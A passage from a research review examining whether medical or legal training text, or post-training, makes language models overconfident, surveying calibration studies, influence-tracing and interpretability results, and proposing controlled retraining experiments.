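The study's formula suggests that the curves plot the probability of "true" against the share of statements that are true. If so, only the part of Meditron's curve where the probability of "true" is above 50% shows overconfidence in the usual sense. Suppose Meditron gives "true" a probability of 45% for 100 statements, of which 25 are true. The point lies below the diagonal, which looks like overconfidence, but Meditron would answer "false" to all 100 with 55% confidence and be right 75 times, so it would be underconfident in its answers.

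The study mixes the effects of medical text, post-training and model generation, so the medical models' better calibration isn't evidence for or against an effect of the text. All the open general models in the study were Instruct versions, which had been through post-training, while the versions of Meditron and Me-LLaMA were not chat models. If post-training worsens calibration, the medical models would be better calibrated even if the medical text had no effect. The medical models were also built on Llama 2, which the study didn't include.

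### Fine-tuning on medical questions

*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) provides the most direct report of a medical model being more overconfident than a general one. It compares Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with UltraMedical, a medical model from the same family, on two tasks based on hospital notes. In the first, the models had to choose the right definition of a medical term from five options. In the second, they had to decide whether a word was jargon that a layperson wouldn't understand.

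| Task | Questions | Instruct, right | UltraMedical, right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a definition | 1,495 | 76.1% | 74.1% |
| Spotting jargon | 2,990 | 58.8% | 53.1% |

On both tasks, UltraMedical's accuracy fell further below its confidence than Instruct's did in the high-confidence groups. Keng and Sun show this in a plot but don't give an ECE.

They also looked at the jargon questions that only one of the models got wrong. UltraMedical alone was wrong on 368, and in 367 of those it called an ordinary word jargon. Instruct alone was wrong on 197, and in 196 of those it missed real jargon. UltraMedical therefore answered "jargon" for 563 of the 565 words. It has a lower threshold for saying yes, which is a bias towards one answer and is different from overconfidence.

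Some of those 367 answers may have been wrongly counted as errors. Every word in the test came from a list of terms that experts had marked as hard for people with a seventh-grade education. Keng and Sun moved a word to the "not jargon" group if its medical definition was close to an everyday one in Wiktionary. For example, UltraMedical was marked wrong on "vaccination", which a medical expert had originally flagged as difficult.

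The size of the models' preference for the wrong answer is better evidence. When only UltraMedical was wrong, it scored the wrong answer 3.04 higher than the right one on average, which corresponds to about 95% confidence. When only Instruct was wrong, the average difference was 1.64, or about 84% confidence. UltraMedical was also more overconfident on the definition task, which doesn't depend on the doubtful labels either.

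UltraMedical's extra training was all fine-tuning. *UltraMedical* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes a collection of about 410,000 medical requests, just over half of them exam questions, with answers written by GPT-4 Turbo. For multiple-choice questions, the developers checked each answer against the key and threw out the wrong ones, so the worked solutions the model learned from always reached the right option. The developers then used preference fine-tuning on answers that GPT-4 had ranked.

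More than 90,000 of the exam questions came from medical textbooks, so the model's training did include textbook content. But that content took the form of questions that the assistant answered with confidence. This is consistent with the worry that imitating an expert who never has doubts makes a model overconfident. It doesn't show that the textbooks themselves caused the overconfidence.

Even as a test of fine-tuning, the comparison isn't clean. Tsinghua C3I Lab says in the model card for *Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical* that it built on Llama 3.1 8B, which suggests the base model, but the accompanying metadata name the Instruct version. If the lab started from the base model, Keng and Sun compared two complete post-training recipes. If it started from Instruct, they compared Instruct with a copy that had extra medical fine-tuning. Keng and Sun acknowledge that they can't isolate the effect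 of the fine-tuning. They tried to train a controlled version, but the results weren't good enough to use.

The tasks also matter. According to its model card, UltraMedical scores about 5 points higher than Instruct on a group of medical tests. It could be better calibrated than Instruct on exam questions but worse calibrated on jargon, where its accuracy fell.

Another medical model moved in the opposite direction. Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, gave Gemma 3 27B and MedGemma-27B 1,552 questions from the exam that Spanish doctors take to get specialist training. MedGemma's confidence was 4.7 points lower than Gemma 3's, and its accuracy was 2.3 points lower (about 73.5% compared with 75.8%). The gap between confidence and accuracy was therefore 2.4 points smaller, and ECE fell by a similar amount, 2.6 points.

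MedGemma's confidence was no better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, so it seems to have fallen for right and wrong answers alike. Under the exam's scoring, answering a question raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 25%. Even the two models' least confident answers were right more often than that, so neither model could gain by leaving questions blank.

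It isn't clear that comparing the two Gemma models tests the effect of medical text. *A Multi-faceted Analysis of Cognitive Abilities* (Jeon and Lee, 2025) lists clinical literature and hospital records among MedGemma's training data, while Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues call the extra training fine-tuning. Neither study separates the effect of the text from the effect of fine-tuning.

Jeon and Lee asked both models to check whether reports of clinical trials included the required information, and to state their confidence. Both were overconfident, especially when the prompt told them to play an expert auditor. But the study scored accuracy by how closely the sentences a model picked matched those chosen by experts, with a strict cut-off that kept both models' scores low, and low scores make almost any stated confidence look excessive. The study also lists 1,986 results, although 572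 items, two models and three prompts should give 3,432. Because of these problems, the study adds little to the comparison.

### Law and finance

The legal results come from small classifiers based on BERT, an older kind of model that learns to fill in missing words and doesn't write answers. These results can't show how a legal chatbot would behave, but some of the legal studies come closer to the ideal design than the medical studies do, because the researchers gave every model the same fine-tuning.

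In *The Craft of Selective Prediction*, Santosh, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned five such models to predict which human rights had allegedly been violated in a case, and which violations the European Court of Human Rights had found, from the facts of the case. One model was pretrained only on general text, while the other four models' pretraining included different mixtures of legal text. The general model was the worst at giving its right answers more confidence than its wrong ones, so legal text seems to have helped.

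Among the three legal models of the same size, however, the order was reversed. The model trained on no text from the European Court did best, and the one trained on the largest share did worst. Santosh and colleagues suggest that models trained on that court's judgments pick up accidental cues and become overconfident in them. This could also matter for medical chatbots, which may have trained on the same guidelines that a test draws on. But the evidence comes from three models that different teams built in different ways, and the measures show how well confidence ranks answers, not whether it is too high.

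*Parameter-Efficient Legal Domain Adaptation* (2022) does report ECE. The middle row is the most useful because it adds legal text to a general model before the same fine-tuning:

| Model, after fine-tuning | Reddit legal questions | Law Stack Exchange | European human rights cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model | 0.158 | 0.243 | 0.320 |
| General model with further training on legal text | 0.152 | 0.214 | 0.320 |
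| LEGAL-BERT | 0.454 | 0.165 | 0.245 |

The added text did no visible harm and may have helped a little on the Law Stack Exchange questions. LEGAL-BERT, which was trained on legal text from the start, did far worse than the general model on Reddit and better on the other two sets. The two models differ in more than their training text, so it is hard to attribute these differences to the text.

None of these studies tests SaulLM or any finance model, such as BloombergGPT or FinMA, and none measures whether added professional text changes how often a model hedges or declines to answer. That comparison therefore still needs to be done for law and finance chatbots, though some of the models for it already exist. The base versions of SaulLM and Mistral 7B would make a reasonable pair.

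### A cleaner test

The results weaken one form of the pretraining explanation, that professional text inflates a model's probabilities. If this effect were strong, BioMistral and the general model with added legal text should both have had clearly higher calibration errors, and neither did. There could still be an effect too small to distinguish from noise. The results don't weaken the other form, that the text sets the tone. UltraMedical suggests that medical fine-tuning can make a model more overconfident, but MedGemma shows that medical training doesn't always do so.

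A small experiment could improve on this. Researchers could take Llama 2 7B and Meditron-7B, both before any chat tuning, and post-train them with the same data and settings, then do the same with Llama 2 13B and Me-LLaMA-13B. Testing all four models before and after post-training would show whether the medical text made a difference and whether post-training removed it. It wouldn't show whether medical text has a different effect from other text.

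A full test needs control over the text itself. From an Olmo 3 checkpoint before late pretraining, researchers would make four copies and train each on the same number of tokens:

1. general web text;
2. medical text as its authors wrote it;
3. the same medical text with expressions of doubt removed;
4. the same medical text with expressions of doubt added.

Careless rewriting could teach the model different facts. For example, changing "the drug may cause nausea" to "the drug causes nausea" changes the medical claim. It would be safer to add or remove only phrases about the author's belief, such as "we think" or "it appears that". All four copies would then go through the same late pretraining and post-training.

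Researchers would test each copy before and after post-training. MedQA and MedMCQA together have 5,456 questions, enough to measure the gap between confidence and accuracy to within about 1.3 points. That precision is barely enough to detect an effect as small as BioMistral's, so repeating the training with different random seeds would help. They should also measure hedging and abstention on open questions.

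It would also help to separate questions whose answers appear in the added text from those whose answers don't. *Fact or Guesswork?* reports accuracy ranging from 41% for signs and symptoms to 95% for proteins, and links the low scores to rare terms. If medical text makes a model sound more certain about everything but more accurate only on the facts the text covers, the harm would show up in questions about the rare conditions the text omits, and an average over all questions could hide it.

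If the second copy had a larger gap than the first at similar accuracy, it would mean that medical text inflates confidence. If the third copy hedged less than the fourth after post-training, it would mean that the wording of the source text affects the assistant's tone. If the copies differed before post-training but gave nearly identical answers afterwards, changing the textbooks would do little for users unless developers also changed the post-training.

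## Tracing confident wording to training documents and model components

Comparing models can show which stage of training changed their confidence, but not which documents or parts of the model were responsible. Researchers have searched training data for documents that influenced a stated confidence, and have located parts of chat-tuned models that raise it. Neither method has established whether pretraining text or post-training causes the overconfidence. Changing the data and retraining the model is a stronger test, but the closest experiments have changed the answers used in fine-tuning, not the hedges in pretraining text.

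### Searching for influential documents

Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, developed a method called TracVC. They applied it to OLMo and Llama models with about 4,800 short factual questions. It works in four steps:

1. The model answers a question, and a second prompt asks for the probability, from 0 to 1, that the answer is correct.
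2. A keyword search of the training data finds the ten documents that best match the question and answer (content documents) and the ten that best match the confidence prompt and the stated probability (confidence documents).
3. The software gives each document an influence score.
4. It compares every content document with every confidence document, which makes 100 pairs per question. The ratio is the number of pairs in which the content document scores higher, divided by the number in which the confidence document does.

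The influence score uses gradients. A text's gradient shows how to adjust a model's internal numbers to make that text more probable. If a document's gradient $g_d$ points in much the same direction as the gradient $g_c$ of the exchange about confidence, training on the document should make the exchange more probable too. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\psi=\frac{g_d\cdot g_c}{\lVert g_d\rVert\,\lVert g_c\rVert}$$

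A score of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means no relation. When OLMo-7B stated its confidence about the genre of Foxy Brown, some confidence documents scored above 0.3, even though the search had selected them for words like "confidence" and not for their relevance to the question.

The table shows three ways of summarising the scores. The last column converts the ratio into the share of pairs in which the content document scored higher:

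| Model | Highest-scoring document | Average scores | Ratio | Pairs won by content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | Over half were confidence documents from pretraining | Higher for content | 0.78 | 44% |
| OLMo-7B | Over half were confidence documents from pretraining | Mostly overlapping | 1.16 | 54% |
| OLMo2-7B | Content documents were the largest group | Often higher for content | 1.42 | 59% |

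Xia and colleagues suggest that OLMo2-13B may imitate expressions of certainty instead of basing its confidence on relevant material. This would support the pretraining explanation, but their three summaries of document influence give conflicting results. For OLMo-7B, the highest-scoring document usually matched only the confidence phrase, yet content documents scored higher than confidence documents in more than half of the pairs. For OLMo2-13B, confidence documents scored higher in more than half of the pairs, but content documents scored higher on average. Xia and colleagues prefer the pairwise ratio because the single most influential document can be misleading. Even by that measure, content documents scored higher in 44% of the OLMo2-13B pairs, which is not far from half.

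The Allen Institute pretrained both OLMo 2 models on the same data mix and fine-tuned both on the same example answers, though their later post-training data differed somewhat. If their ratios fall on opposite sides of 1, the difference is probably due more to model size or noise than to the content of the training documents.

### What the influence scores leave out

Xia and colleagues repeated the calculation without the stated probability. The ratios barely changed, from 0.78 to 0.75 for OLMo2-13B and from 1.42 to 1.41 for OLMo2-7B. They take this as a sign that the method is robust, but a score that hardly changes without the probability can't explain why a model wrote "0.95" rather than "0.60". The score seems to measure mostly how a document relates to the question, the answer and the wording of the prompt.

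A small change could fix this. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, compare a document's influence on two nearly identical texts. Applied to confidence, the score would be

$$\Delta\psi(d)=\psi(d\mid\text{"0.95"})-\psi(d\mid\text{"0.60"})$$

with the same question and answer in both. A document with a high score would favour the higher figure specifically.

The keyword search is a bigger problem for the pretraining explanation. It finds documents that mention probability or confidence, whether or not their wording is confident. A textbook page that names a treatment without hedging contains none of those keywords, so TracVC could only count it as a content document. The method therefore can't test whether unhedged text teaches a model to write unhedged answers.

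The search also covered the wrong pretraining corpus for OLMo 2, because Xia and colleagues used an existing index of Dolma 1.7. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, about 95% of the tokens in OLMo 2's main pretraining stage came from a different collection of web pages, and less than 3% from parts of Dolma. The two corpora may share some pages, but many of the pretraining documents identified as influential may never have been in OLMo 2's training data. The post-training search used the right data and gave ratios of 0.80 for OLMo2-13B and 1.72 for OLMo2-7B.

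Post-training changed the ratio in opposite directions in different models. DPO or reinforcement learning on checkable answers raised it for OLMo-7B and Llama 3.1 8B but not for the OLMo 2 models. The ratio rarely crossed 1, so Xia and colleagues suggest that pretraining may determine whether a model falls above or below 1. However, the earliest checkpoints they tested had already been through supervised fine-tuning, which could have determined this instead. They also used no medical, legal or financial question sets.

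Influence scores are noisy even with the right corpus. Sindlinger and colleagues tested them by removing every sentence with a certain property from a corpus, such as a particular grammatical construction or a fact about the world. They trained one small model on the full corpus and another on the rest. If only the first model learned the property, it must have learned it from the removed sentences, so a good influence method should score those sentences highly. The high-scoring sentences were relevant on average, but they didn't always have the property. One of the three methods tested compares gradients much as TracVC does.

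A flat, confident tone probably doesn't come from particular sentences, although their test assumes it does. If a model learns the tone from millions of pages, each page has almost no influence of its own, and a list of the ten most influential pages will miss the cause.

### Finding the components that raise stated confidence

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, examined the internal workings of two chat-tuned models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. These models process text in a series of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP block, which transforms the information at each token.

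The models answered factual questions and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99. The researchers measured the bias towards high ratings by subtracting the average logit of six low numbers from the average logit of six high ones, such as 85 and 90. They then took questions that a model had got wrong and replaced its answer in the prompt with the correct one, changing nothing else. They kept only the cases in which this sharply reduced the bias for further study. They found the components that contributed most to the reduction by tracing which internal connections accounted for it.

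These components were mainly in the middle and later layers. In Qwen, which has 36 layers, they were nearly all MLP blocks from layer 24 onwards. In Llama, they included two attention heads near the middle. Cutting 3,000 connections, less than 1% of the total, removed 74% to 79% of the pull towards high numbers. At least eight of the top ten components in each model recurred across question sets, so the mechanism doesn't seem specific to one test.

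The researchers then changed the ten top components while the model was rating its confidence. One method, mean ablation, replaced each component's output with an average taken from the prompts with correct answers. The other, steering, subtracted part of the difference between the original and altered prompts:

$$h_{\text{new}}=h-\alpha v$$

Here $h$ is a component's output, $v$ is the average difference, and α sets the strength. The table shows ECE before and after:

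| Model and question set | Unchanged | Mean ablation | Steering, best α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, PopQA | 0.492 | 0.295 | 0.111 |
| Llama, PopQA | 0.570 | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| Qwen, NQOpen | 0.551 | 0.374 | 0.103 |
| Llama, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.245 | 0.088 |
| Qwen, MMLU | 0.281 | 0.261 | 0.188 |
| Llama, MMLU | 0.171 | 0.166 | 0.074 |

The improvement was large on PopQA and NQOpen, which ask for short factual answers, and smaller on MMLU, the only set with professional subjects. The results in the steering column are somewhat inflated because they use the strength that turned out to work best.

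A lower ECE also doesn't mean that the ratings became more informative. Raising α from 0.5 to 0.6 cut Llama's ECE on PopQA from 0.063 to 0.020, but its Brier score got worse, from 0.146 to 0.161. The answers were already fixed, so accuracy can't explain this. The stronger setting probably made right and wrong answers harder to tell apart by their ratings. Zhao and colleagues also tried Platt scaling, which adjusts the ratings afterwards using a simple formula fitted to questions with known answers. It gave a lower ECE than changing the components in all four cases they compared, so the experiment is more useful as evidence about the mechanism than as a way to fix overconfidence.

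The most interesting result comes from a control test on Qwen. Asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, the model had answered "architect", when he was a politician. Replacing "architect" with the truth lowered the pull towards high confidence, but other replacements did much the same. The average drops across such questions were:

| Replacement for the model's answer | Example | Average drop |
|---|---|---|
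| Correct answer | politician | 8.50 |
| Correct answer in other words | political leader | 8.24 |
| Another plausible wrong answer | priest | 7.71 |
| Unrelated phrase of similar length | board game | 8.68 |

The components therefore seem to respond to whether the model chose the answer, not to whether the answer is true. This fits the finding by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues that chat-tuned models assign more confidence to answers labelled as their own.

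But Zhao and colleagues had selected cases in which the correct answer lowered confidence. In cases where it raised confidence, they found a completely different set of ten top components. So the models may also have components that respond to the truth, which the main analysis left out.

Other evidence suggests that stated confidence carries some information. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) studied mainly Gemma 3 27B, whose ratings had an AUROC of 71%. It found that the model forms an estimate while processing its answer and stores it at the next token, before the prompt asks for a rating. When the researchers copied the stored state from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, the rating fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. The stored estimate also predicted ratings better than token probabilities alone. The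 two studies are compatible if a model makes a partly useful estimate and other components then push the rating up.

### Why testing chat-tuned models leaves the origin open

Zhao and colleagues tested only chat-tuned models, so the components they found could have worked the same way in the base models, or post-training could have created or strengthened the mechanism. They propose comparing base, supervised and RLHF-trained checkpoints as the next step.

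In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared entropy neurons in base and post-trained models. These neurons, which *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes, make a model's next-token probabilities sharper or flatter with little effect on their order, much as temperature does. If post-training sharpens probabilities, they are an obvious possible cause. Du and colleagues identified ten in the last layer of each model and found that base and post-trained versions had largely the same ones, with very similar weights. They conclude that entropy neurons can't explain the difference in confidence. However, the comparison covered the neurons' weights, and the same neurons could still be more active after post-training.

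Du and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell true statements from false ones using the base model's internal states. On the chat-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, it worked about as well as a classifier trained on that version. For statements about cities, it was right 95.9% of the time and the other classifier 94.7%. Post-training apparently preserved the model's information about truth. Tan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about confidence when they recovered calibrated estimates from chat-tuned models.

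Researchers could look for the origin of the components that Zhao and colleagues found by repeating the analysis on every Tülu 3 checkpoint and its Llama base model. They would need solved examples to get ratings from the base model. If the same components raised its ratings by as much, post-training couldn't have created them. The result still wouldn't show which text created them, because late pretraining often includes instruction data.

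### Changing the data and retraining

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, changed the answers in fine-tuning data. They asked the Llama 2 7B base model each trivia question 12 times and counted its errors to find out which questions were unfamiliar to it. Then they fine-tuned three copies:

| Answers in the fine-tuning data | Behaviour on unfamiliar test questions |
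|---|---|
| The correct answer to every question | Mostly wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, correct answers for the rest | Increasingly "I don't know" |
| As many "I don't know" answers, placed at random | "I don't know" no more often than on familiar questions |

The last two copies were trained on the same number of admissions of ignorance, but only one learned when to make them. This supports the worry that example answers stating facts a model hasn't learned teach it to guess. It also suggests that adding hedges to text at random would make a model hedge more without making its hedges more useful.

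Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, used influence scores to pick 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples for four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They rewrote the answers in those examples and retrained each model from the same base, with the examples in the same order. Rewriting the answers as abstentions made the models decline more unanswerable questions, while rewriting them to give an answer made the models decline fewer. Both effects were larger than those from rewriting random examples.

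Deleting the chosen examples or doubling their weight had weak effects, sometimes in the opposite direction from the one predicted. This matters for TracVC because an influence score is supposed to predict how the model would change if an example had more or less weight. If it predicts this poorly for fine-tuning examples, a high score for a web page is little reason to think that removing the page would make the model less confident.

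Neither experiment changed the hedging in pretraining text. Researchers could do this with the earlier design for medical text, which removes expressions of doubt from one copy and adds them to another. Training small models from scratch would improve the design, because no earlier text would have influenced their tone. Researchers could also remove the hedged sentences from a third copy and replace them with the same amount of unhedged text.

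Researchers could also add passages about invented diseases to the training text, so that they would know exactly what each model had been trained on about those diseases. Half of the passages would state the treatment flatly, and half would hedge with "it appears that". In each half, some diseases would appear fifty times and others once. If a model copies the tone of its training text, it should hedge about the diseases with hedged passages, including those it has learned well, and write flatly about the others, including those it gets wrong. If its hedges reflect its own uncertainty, it should hedge about the diseases that appeared once, regardless of how their passages were worded.

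Tracing examines a model that has already been trained on all its text, so it can't show what tone the model would have had with different text, or whether thousands of similar pages would have produced the same habit without the pages identified by tracing.

Someone would need to check the rewritten text by hand, because a chatbot that prepared the corpus could introduce the bias under study. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) reports that language models change how certain a claim sounds when they rephrase it, and lists both pretraining text and post-training as possible causes. Filtering could also leave in text that teaches the same habit. Sindlinger and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers removed phrases like "a beautiful five days" from a corpus, and models still learned the construction from related ones. A model that had never read "may" or "perhaps" might likewise learn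 to hedge from other wording, so a small effect from filtering wouldn't prove that the text is unimportant.

Scale is the main limitation. Sindlinger and colleagues trained their models on at most 5.6 billion tokens, compared with 4.05 trillion for OLMo 2 7B. Researchers would need to repeat the experiment at several sizes to see whether the effect of the hedges grows or shrinks.
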